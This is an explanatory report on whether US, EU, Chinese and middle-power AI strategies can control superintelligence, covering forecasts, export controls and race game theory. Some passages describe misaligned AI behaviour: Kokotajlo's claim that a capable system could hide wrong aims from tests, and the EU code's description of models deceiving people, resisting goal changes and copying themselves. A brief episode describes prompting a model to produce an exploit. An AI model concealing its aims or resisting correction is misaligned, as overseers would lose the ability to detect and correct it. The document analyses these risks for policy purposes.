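# Can national AI strategies control the emergence of superintelligence, and what would global oversight require?

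## What would it mean for a country to control the emergence of superintelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across essentially all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at essentially all of those tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that a few writers believe AGI has already arrived. Nobody has yet publicly demonstrated a superintelligence, however. Several of the largest AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, began with the aim of building AGI. Governments have responded with national strategies. Whether any of these strategies gives a country control over superintelligence depends partly on what "control" means, and people use the word in several different senses.

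The key terms are loosely defined. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) objects that "human-level AI" leaves open which humans and which abilities, and proposes defining AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Many existing systems have one or two of these. A chess program is highly intelligent but narrow, while a chatbot may be general but still need a person to check its work. The term "superintelligence" can also mislead, because US official documents have used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general since September 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

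### How AI systems become more capable

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which consist of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. Developers choose a task and a way to score performance on it, and a computer then repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the score, a process called training. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question, is called inference.

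Training needs compute, data and algorithms. Compute is processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Data is whatever the network learns from, including text, images and practice problems with checkable answers. Algorithms are the design of the network, the scoring and the training procedure. A better algorithm can get the same capability out of less compute, so a country can't judge capability by counting chips alone. But chips are physical objects from a handful of manufacturers, so a government can find them more easily than it can find algorithms.

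An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and so speed up the development of better AI systems. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI assistance speeds up research but does not by itself give a company more chips or data. Research also has diminishing returns, because people find the easiest ideas first and every experiment draws on the same limited stock of compute. For the loop to keep accelerating, each improvement in the AI systems doing the research must increase research output by more than the next improvement increases in difficulty. Whether this condition would hold is the main technical dispute behind the forecasts below.

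Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers and society intend. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. The two are connected because developers can read a system's weights but mostly cannot interpret them, and testing helps only up to a point. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads work on scenarios such as *AI 2027* at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a very capable system with the wrong aims might recognise that they were wrong and hide them until it no longer needed to. Tests would then miss some of the worst failures. OpenAI conceded in *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of its progress, that it does not yet know how to get safely to full self-improvement by AI.

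### Four things a country might want to control

A government might want to decide whether anyone builds superintelligence on its own territory and have a say in whether anyone builds it abroad. It might want the system to be safe wherever it comes from, meaning that the system is aligned and humans can still stop it. It might care most about who commands the system, which could be a company, a foreign government, the country's own executive, or a body that answers to a wider public.

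A hypothetical country of thirty million people has good universities, a few data centres and no company near the front of AI development. Its parliament bans the training of any system that might become superintelligent and pays for a competent inspectorate. Nobody in the country ever breaks the law, but two years later a laboratory on another continent trains a superintelligence.

The ban achieved what parliament intended, though nobody in the country was close to building such a system. Parliament had no vote on the foreign laboratory's decision. Its inspectors never saw the training run, so they had no influence on whether the system was safe. If humans lose control of it, the country's borders will offer little protection. If the system is safe, the laboratory's managers, or the government they answer to, will give it its instructions. The imagined country can bargain with them and may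 have something to offer, such as a market or a component that chipmakers need, but the domestic ban contributes only indirectly to that diplomacy.

A country that hosts a leading laboratory is in a stronger position. It can stop or delay work at home, which may change the date at which superintelligence first appears anywhere. It may also be able to take control of a superintelligence built there. Its power over safety is more limited, because no order can guarantee that a laboratory will solve an open research problem by a given date. Like the smaller country, it has no legal authority over foreign rivals.

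Safety and command are easily confused, especially by people who think of superintelligence as a weapon. Kokotajlo's comparison with nuclear weapons, in the same interview with Rodriguez and Cox, shows the difference. On safety, he considers a nuclear arsenal very unlikely to turn on the state that owns it, but thinks it more likely than not that AIs would do so under current conditions. On command, he argues that a president could not realistically use nuclear weapons to become dictator at home, whereas a superintelligence would also be effective in internal political struggles. A system perfectly aligned to the wishes of a few people could therefore still do great damage to a democracy.

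Rendall and colleagues make a similar distinction for states. A state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace the anarchy among nations with a hierarchy it leads. If the superintelligence escaped human control, the AI itself might lead that hierarchy. A country can therefore win by the usual standards of great-power competition and still lose everything it hoped to gain. How likely this is depends on how hard alignment proves to be, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

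### Two kinds of national strategy

Under a rapid-deployment strategy, a country builds and spreads AI as fast as possible, with few binding limits, to gain or keep a lead. Under a cautious-regulation strategy, it puts binding safety duties or limits on AI before or during deployment. Advocates of the two strategies tend to have different kinds of control in mind. Those who favour speed worry mainly about who will control the most powerful systems, and think a country in the lead can also insist on safety. Those who favour regulation start with AI within their own country, and hope that foreign developers will adapt to its rules or that other governments will copy them.

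These are ideal types, and a country can mix them. A government can speed up permits for data centres while requiring safety tests of the models that run in them, and a regulator with strict rules may exempt the research that matters most. Rendall and colleagues, for example, quote the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning an AI race, but Stan reports that in September 2026 the administration also agreed with China to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Asking which kind of control a particular policy could deliver is therefore more useful than sorting whole countries into fast and cautious.

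### Where AI stands in December 2026

In mathematics, AI systems have gone from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites a case in which AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward each. For superintelligence, performance in AI research matters more, because the feedback loop would start there.

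In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, completed delegated research tasks without human intervention. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35% over the same period. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Results also varied widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

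None of this amounts to an automated laboratory. In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at the company still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning was only a minimal fraction of the agents' output. The human share may be shrinking, though. Staff interviewed for OpenAI's November report credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

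The best evidence of how much faster AI as a whole is improving comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, which examined Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October. Counts of finished tasks do not measure this overall improvement. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. If the overall rate of progress has nearly doubled, the research work alone must have sped up by considerably more because, as Linch notes, the chips and the data did not multiply along with it.

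This evidence has weaknesses. The acceleration falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other laboratories, and the tasks it covers have clear answers, so they may be a poor guide to research with vaguer goals. Outsiders also cannot check the whole argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its internal threshold for dramatic acceleration, which it defines as progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has probably crossed that threshold already. It seems safe to conclude that AI is speeding up AI research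 at the leading companies, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

### When might superintelligence arrive?

Forecasts have changed quickly. In July 2026 Kokotajlo thought the full automation of AI research was as likely to happen before the end of 2028 as after. The METR assessment changed his mind. On November 10 he and his co-authors wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones.

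Their update relies heavily on one study of one company. METR's numbers imply that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its historical level (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). Under the group's most aggressive earlier model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They admit that they rushed the post and may have made modelling errors. Such a large surprise is a good reason to shorten the forecast, but it is also a reason to question the model.

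The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed position in the same month. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The argument rests largely on AI's record in mathematics, where it has done best on well-defined problems with checkable answers. Patel thinks progress in AI depends more on this kind of work than progress in mathematics does, because a laboratory mostly needs to know whether a new training method works rather than why.

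Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced. His median date for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, his discussion with Kokotajlo (Patel, 2026). Erdil doubts that better AI researchers could sustain the feedback loop through many orders of magnitude of improvement with a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. He thinks this is possible, but that the current evidence is too weak to make it the likely outcome.

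The forecasts of late 2028 and 2040 are more than a decade apart, but they are for different events. Kokotajlo's was for the automation of AI research, which is one occupation, while Erdil's was for full automation without that restriction. Kokotajlo's group also uses several milestones. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast an "Automated Coder", which replaces only a company's software engineers. The November update put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, a much more demanding condition than replacing AI researchers. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, made a forecast about AI's power. According to Patel's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he gave a one in three chance, without a slowdown, within a year of superintelligence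 strong enough to overthrow the government.

Erdil and Kokotajlo differ less on one question they both answered, which was how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the probability at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. They agreed that this is not a huge difference and that governments need a plan in either case. Even by Erdil's estimate, a government choosing a strategy now has about a one in five chance of facing such an explosion within little more than two years, which is less than a normal parliamentary term.

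## What do the main national AI strategies do about superintelligence?

The United States, the European Union and China have no laws specifically for superintelligence. They have rules on cyber risk, product safety, online content and trade, and their governments could apply some of these to a laboratory that was close to building it. How far they could go depends on the details of the rules and, in the American case, on a power that nobody had used against an AI model before this year.

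Comparisons of the three often start from their philosophies. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025) sorted policy documents from 2017 to 2024 into a rights-based European model, a market-based American one, and a Chinese one based on central planning and binding legislation. These labels still have some use, but they would not have helped anyone predict that the American government would be the one to force a leading company to withdraw its newest models in June 2026.

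### The United States

The Trump administration's declared aim is to win the AI race. It called its July 2025 strategy *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, and Trump has since said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The plan calls for lighter regulation, more data centres and power, and exports of American AI to allies. The administration also recommended research on controlling AI systems and government testing of leading models for national-security risks. But the plan binds nobody outside the executive branch, and it sets no capability level at which a company would have to stop.

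The administration's main instrument for the most capable models is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or permits for developing or releasing models.

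This leaves out a lot that matters for a project approaching superintelligence. The tests measure hacking ability, not skill at AI research, although a model that was very good at one would probably be good at the other. The 30 days also count back from release to outsiders, whereas an intelligence explosion would start inside the company. The policy analyst Dave Kasten made this point in a comment quoted in Transformer's June newsletter *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, noting that Anthropic had released its Mythos model internally about a month before the US government knew of it.

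Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether participating companies could share models with foreign governments. According to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), at the start of October Trump also announced a voluntary accord on concerns about AI that the leaders of six major US technology companies had signed. Because the accord is voluntary, it gives the government no new legal power over the companies.

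The binding US rules that come closest to addressing superintelligence are in state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. The law defines catastrophic risk by its scale, such as more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars of damage in one incident, and lists a model evading its developer's control among the causes. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company like Anthropic, which investors valued at $900 billion in June.

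In Congress, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which Transformer rated the most serious AI safety bill so far. It would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, $100 million a year and have it license private auditors. Developers of leading models would have to hire one of these auditors to judge whether the company's precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate and whether it was following them. The June text did not require companies to follow their auditor's advice, though an aide to Trahan said the final bill would. In exchange, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years.

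House Democrats signalled that they would oppose the bill because they did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterm elections. Democrats then won both houses in November. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the same newsletter, concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it. Other bills, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, are early attempts to address some of the same problems.

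The United States also has some influence over what other countries can build, because it restricts exports of advanced AI chips. In June, the Commerce Department issued guidance clarifying that the restrictions extend to Chinese-headquartered firms operating outside China. Yet the administration has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing.

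### How Washington took two models off the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive raised security concerns with the Treasury Secretary, according to The Next Web (2026).

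On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it gave no specific details of the security concern.

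In American law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export, known as a "deemed export". The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called an order restricting foreigners' access to these models the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody, including Americans.

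Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), presents the Amazon finding as minor. In the company's tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit. One of these was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which no order to Anthropic could restrict. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but it also reports that researchers at CAISI, part of the department that sent the letter, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

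Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique that Amazon had found. It works in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding work more often. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic also promised to give government testers more access to future models before release, along with staff and computing power to help them.

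On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about twenty government-approved partners instead of launching it publicly as planned, saying the government had requested this. The public launch was cleared on 8 July. Conner, writing for a think tank close to the Democrats, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) that these steps amount to licensing without a statute. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reaches much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

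The episode shows that a government can make a company in its territory stop offering a model within hours, without a new law, a published standard or a hearing. The disclaimer in the executive order did not prevent this, because the Commerce Department acted under different powers.

Stopping a project working toward superintelligence would take more than this directive. It restricted access, and nothing in Anthropic's description of it prevented American staff from using the model in-house or training its successor. A long ban on foreign employees might slow a laboratory considerably, but this one lasted eighteen days. The government also depended on a warning from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business. If Anthropic had used the system only internally, Amazon's researchers could not have tested it.

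The method also works only while a company keeps the weights on servers it controls. Some developers release "open-weight" models, which anybody can download and run. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control once the weights are public, so export controls have to act at particular chokepoints. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models, so it may not have many alternatives to export controls.

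The Center for American Progress warns that, without public rules on who controls the most powerful systems, an administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. This is hypothetical, but nothing in the published order would prevent it. Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about the remedy. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. OpenAI proposed in June that CAISI evaluate the most capable models but have no power to approve or block them.

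### The European Union

The stated purpose of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. European governments also want more AI of their own, but they are behind. Kasneci, Gasser and colleagues (2025), in *Europe's AI Imperative*, put annual venture capital for AI in the EU at about an eighth of the American figure and judged Europe's computing capacity insufficient for cutting-edge training. In June 2026 the EU unveiled a plan to triple its data-centre capacity, but for now it mostly regulates models trained by companies elsewhere.

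The Act's most relevant provisions cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough that their failure or misuse could do harm across society. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or arithmetic operations by a computer. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed would reach that threshold in about a month. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends. They may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite crossing it, and the Commission may add models that fall below it to the class.

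Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, carry out its own evaluations and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

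Loss of control appears in the Act only in a recital, which guides interpretation but creates no duties. Independent experts drafted the code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as a way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. The code goes much further than the recital by requiring signatories to always assess loss of control, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Its description of loss of control includes models that deceive people, resist changes to their goals, copy themselves or autonomously create and improve other AI systems, which is close to a description of how an intelligence explosion could go wrong.

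A signatory also decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and commits to continue developing or using a model only if the risk stays within that limit. On paper, the code therefore covers work inside the laboratory. But each company sets its own limit, and signing is optional. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies must still obey the Act, but they can propose their own way of doing so.

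If a company with customers in Europe were approaching superintelligence, the Commission could question the company and eventually bar its models from the European market, but it could not halt a training run in Texas. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. It also does not cover AI made solely for military or national-security purposes, so a government project would be entirely exempt. The Act is less clear about purely internal use. Recital 97 exempts such use for ordinary models but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A company that never offered the model in Europe would probably have a good defence.

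The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, left this part of the Act largely unchanged. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The duties for general-purpose models, including those above 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission's powers to enforce them kept their original timetable.

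### China

China's State Council published a plan in 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 is mostly about adoption and sets a target of 90% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2030. Both focus more on spreading AI through the economy than on building one supremely capable system.

Since 2022, Chinese regulators have issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI services. The 2023 generative AI measures require providers whose services could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Much of this regulation concerns content. Article 2 of the measures excludes organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so the measures would not cover an internal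 project working towards superintelligence.

Beijing can do more than its formal rules set out. In November 2020, regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's stock-market flotation two days before trading was due to start. The government could presumably also stop a training run if it knew about the run and wanted to.

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). If the standards are drafted so that the life cycle includes training, they could close the gap that the 2023 measures left.

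The export controls that China proposed on 16 October are further along. They list 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Lutnick's June order cut off this kind of remote access. The Chinese draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases. It could help Beijing keep foreigners from obtaining an advanced system, but it would not limit building one.

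### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues find that China is not yet obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story of such a race almost entirely to "US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have a commercial interest in light regulation. The clearest official call for a race that they cite came from a US congressional commission, which in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

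Some evidence points the other way. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal and AGI as only a step towards it. Transformer reports that the safety group Neo Research put DeepSeek's v4 Pro only three to six months behind the Western frontier, and that at least seven Chinese universities with military ties were seeking H200 chips through brokers and rented computing power. Beijing has also extended trade-secret protection to data and algorithms. This and the draft export controls weaken the argument based on missing technology controls, though the draft exempts open-source work, which would be odd in a programme modelled on the atomic bomb project.

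This evidence concerns different things. Wu was speaking for a company with a commercial interest in selling cloud services. Military universities might want chips for many reasons unrelated to superintelligence. A country can also try hard to catch up in AI and depend less on American suppliers without pursuing the superintelligence that Washington worries about. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay is only modest evidence of restraint, because a government can fear a technology and pursue it anyway.

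On balance, the public record suggests that Chinese companies are competing hard and that the state wants a strong, independent AI industry. It does not show a state project to build superintelligence first. This conclusion deserves only moderate confidence, because a secret project might leave little trace in public documents. It could also go out of date quickly. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the United States is racing.

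### What a middle power can do

The United Kingdom's main asset is expertise. Its AI Security Institute was among the bodies that tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but it had no power to block the release. British users lost access to the model on 12 June, along with everyone else. The UK's one unusual advantage is that Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Parliament could regulate the company's work there, though Google might respond by moving that work abroad.

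Canada announced a strategy in June that includes a C$500 million fund for domestic AI firms. At the time, Alphabet, Google's parent company, was raising well over a hundred times as much for data centres. The Canadian fund may help build useful companies, but it won't put Canada at the frontier. The Netherlands has more leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government can refuse export licences for those machines. This could slow the growth of computing power abroad, but it doesn't affect the chips that laboratories already own.

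Set against the four kinds of control that a country might want, the three main strategies currently offer the following:

| Kind of control | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone builds it at home | Can force a model off the market; no federal limit on training | Risk duties for large models; broad exemption for research before release | Great informal power over firms; published rules mostly cover public services |
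| Whether anyone builds it abroad | Chip export controls, unevenly applied | Can close its market to a model | Draft controls on exports of its own AI technology |
| Whether it is safe | Voluntary federal tests of cyber capability; some duties in state law | Binding duties to assess and reduce risks; code of practice covers loss of control | Security assessments before public launch; life-cycle standards announced |
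| Who commands it | Executive can influence who gets access, under unpublished rules | Little say over systems that companies keep outside Europe | State could probably take command of a Chinese system |

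## Would the country that moves fastest stay in control?

A country's laws do not bind foreign laboratories, so some people conclude that its safest course is to build superintelligence first. They expect that the country would then control the system and, if it were powerful enough, could use it to stop others from building their own. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, summarizes this attitude as "win first, tidy up later" but considers it a mistake.

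In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would give its owners a decisive military advantage and that the United States had to build it first. Later that year Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes both men and argues that the assumptions behind a race, if true, make the race self-defeating.

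The case for speed depends on four premises. Superintelligence must give its first owner a decisive advantage over states that lack it. A rival must be likely to build it if the leader holds back. The leader must be able to use its lead to make the system safe. The leader's values must also be better than the rival's, since otherwise the rest of the world has little reason to care who wins.

### A decisive advantage

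A decisive military advantage would let one state impose its will on any other, including states with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence could provide this advantage only under two conditions. Military capability would have to jump very quickly, because if it rose gradually, other states could build their own systems or interfere with the leader's. The system would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, since no attacker can safely dictate terms to a country that could destroy its cities.

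Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts think a superintelligence might defeat deterrence by locating and destroying an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by designing a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that either would work well enough. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that the defender could use decoys, randomise its behaviour, isolate its systems from outside networks and deliver warheads by other routes. The attacker could not test the operation in the real world beforehand.

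Rendall and colleagues answer that speculating about what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against confidence, but it gives a government no reason to expect a decisive advantage.

Other analysts doubt that the AI race has a finish line. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes a long-term competition in which countries gain by spreading AI through their economies. Katzke and Futerman accept that competition over AGI might work this way, so they limit their argument to superintelligence.

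Governments may act on the premise even if it is false. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same collection, points out that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology. A government that wrongly expects a decisive advantage may race for it, and a rival that shares the mistake may attack to prevent it.

### A rival that will build it anyway

The public record does not show a Chinese state project to build superintelligence first, but advocates of speed can make their case without being certain that one exists. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is close to building superintelligence. It believes it has a 90% chance of controlling the system and a 10% chance of losing control in a way that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would end in either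 loss of control or Chinese dominance.

A government that considers foreign dominance as bad as extinction will build the system if it sees a 10% risk of extinction from building and a 20% risk of Chinese dominance from holding back. It would hold back only if it put the risk of Chinese dominance below 10%. The choice depends heavily on how the government ranks the two outcomes. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. Somebody with Compton's priorities would not build the system at these odds.

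The example also starts at the last moment. If a country decides to race years earlier, its rival may decide to race too, so the leader cannot treat the rival's chance of building superintelligence as fixed. The leader may also be overtaken, which Rendall and colleagues count as the first part of the "triple risk" in their paper's title, along with war and loss of control. Spies could help the rival catch up, as they helped the Soviet Union by passing it secrets from the Manhattan Project.

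Supporters of racing are right, however, that if one country held back, other developers could carry on. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes could have afforded to train a leading model.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose to race or to restrain themselves. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are illustrative.

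| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 1 each, although they could have had 10 each if both had held back.

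Katzke and Futerman think a different game describes superintelligence better. The next table uses their numbers, arranged so that A's value again comes first.

| Trust dilemma | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the value of winning alone has changed, from 12 to 2. A still races if it expects B to race, but now prefers restraint if it expects restraint from B. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither country gains by changing its choice alone.

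The two tables differ in what each government believes will happen to the winner, though the fear of falling behind is the same in both. In the first table, a government expects the winner to avoid war, control its superintelligence and enjoy a decisive advantage. Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins fits the first table. In the second, a government expects the winner to face a serious danger of war, loss of control or domestic tyranny. Restraint can last only if both governments hold the second belief, because a government that holds the first will race anyway, and the other then does better to race as well.

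A RAND study, as described in a RAND newsletter, found that a prisoner's dilemma could arise in the AGI race, but that cooperation becomes possible if the United States and China decide that the risks of acceleration outweigh the benefits of moving first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise found that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

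A trust dilemma makes an agreement possible in principle, but weak verification may not be enough, because the confidence each side needs depends on the payoffs. In the second table, A should restrain itself if it sees more than about an 11% chance that B will do the same. This fits Katzke and Futerman's claim that checks on compliance could be far from perfect. But if winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, A would need more than 50% confidence. If being left behind were worth −50 instead of 0, with winning still worth 2, A would need about 86%. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, where the United States is on the verge of success, it must be over 90% sure that China will not build the system before restraining itself.

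### War before anyone wins

Katzke and Futerman expect the winner to gain so little because they think the racing countries' own assumptions imply three dangers that a country would have to survive in turn. The first is war. If superintelligence would leave every other state defenceless, a nuclear-armed rival has reason to stop the project before it succeeds. It might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping a limited strike would lead only to a limited war.

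They consider three ways the leader might escape this danger, and find a problem with each. The rival might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing, and the leader would have no reason to hurry. The leader might hide its project, but power use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or the rival might hold off attacking because it thinks it can still win, but then the race is close and the leader has no spare time for safety.

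Loose security lets the rival steal research and keep pace. Very tight security prevents this, but it may make an attack more attractive. It also concentrates the project in fewer places, making the project easier to destroy.

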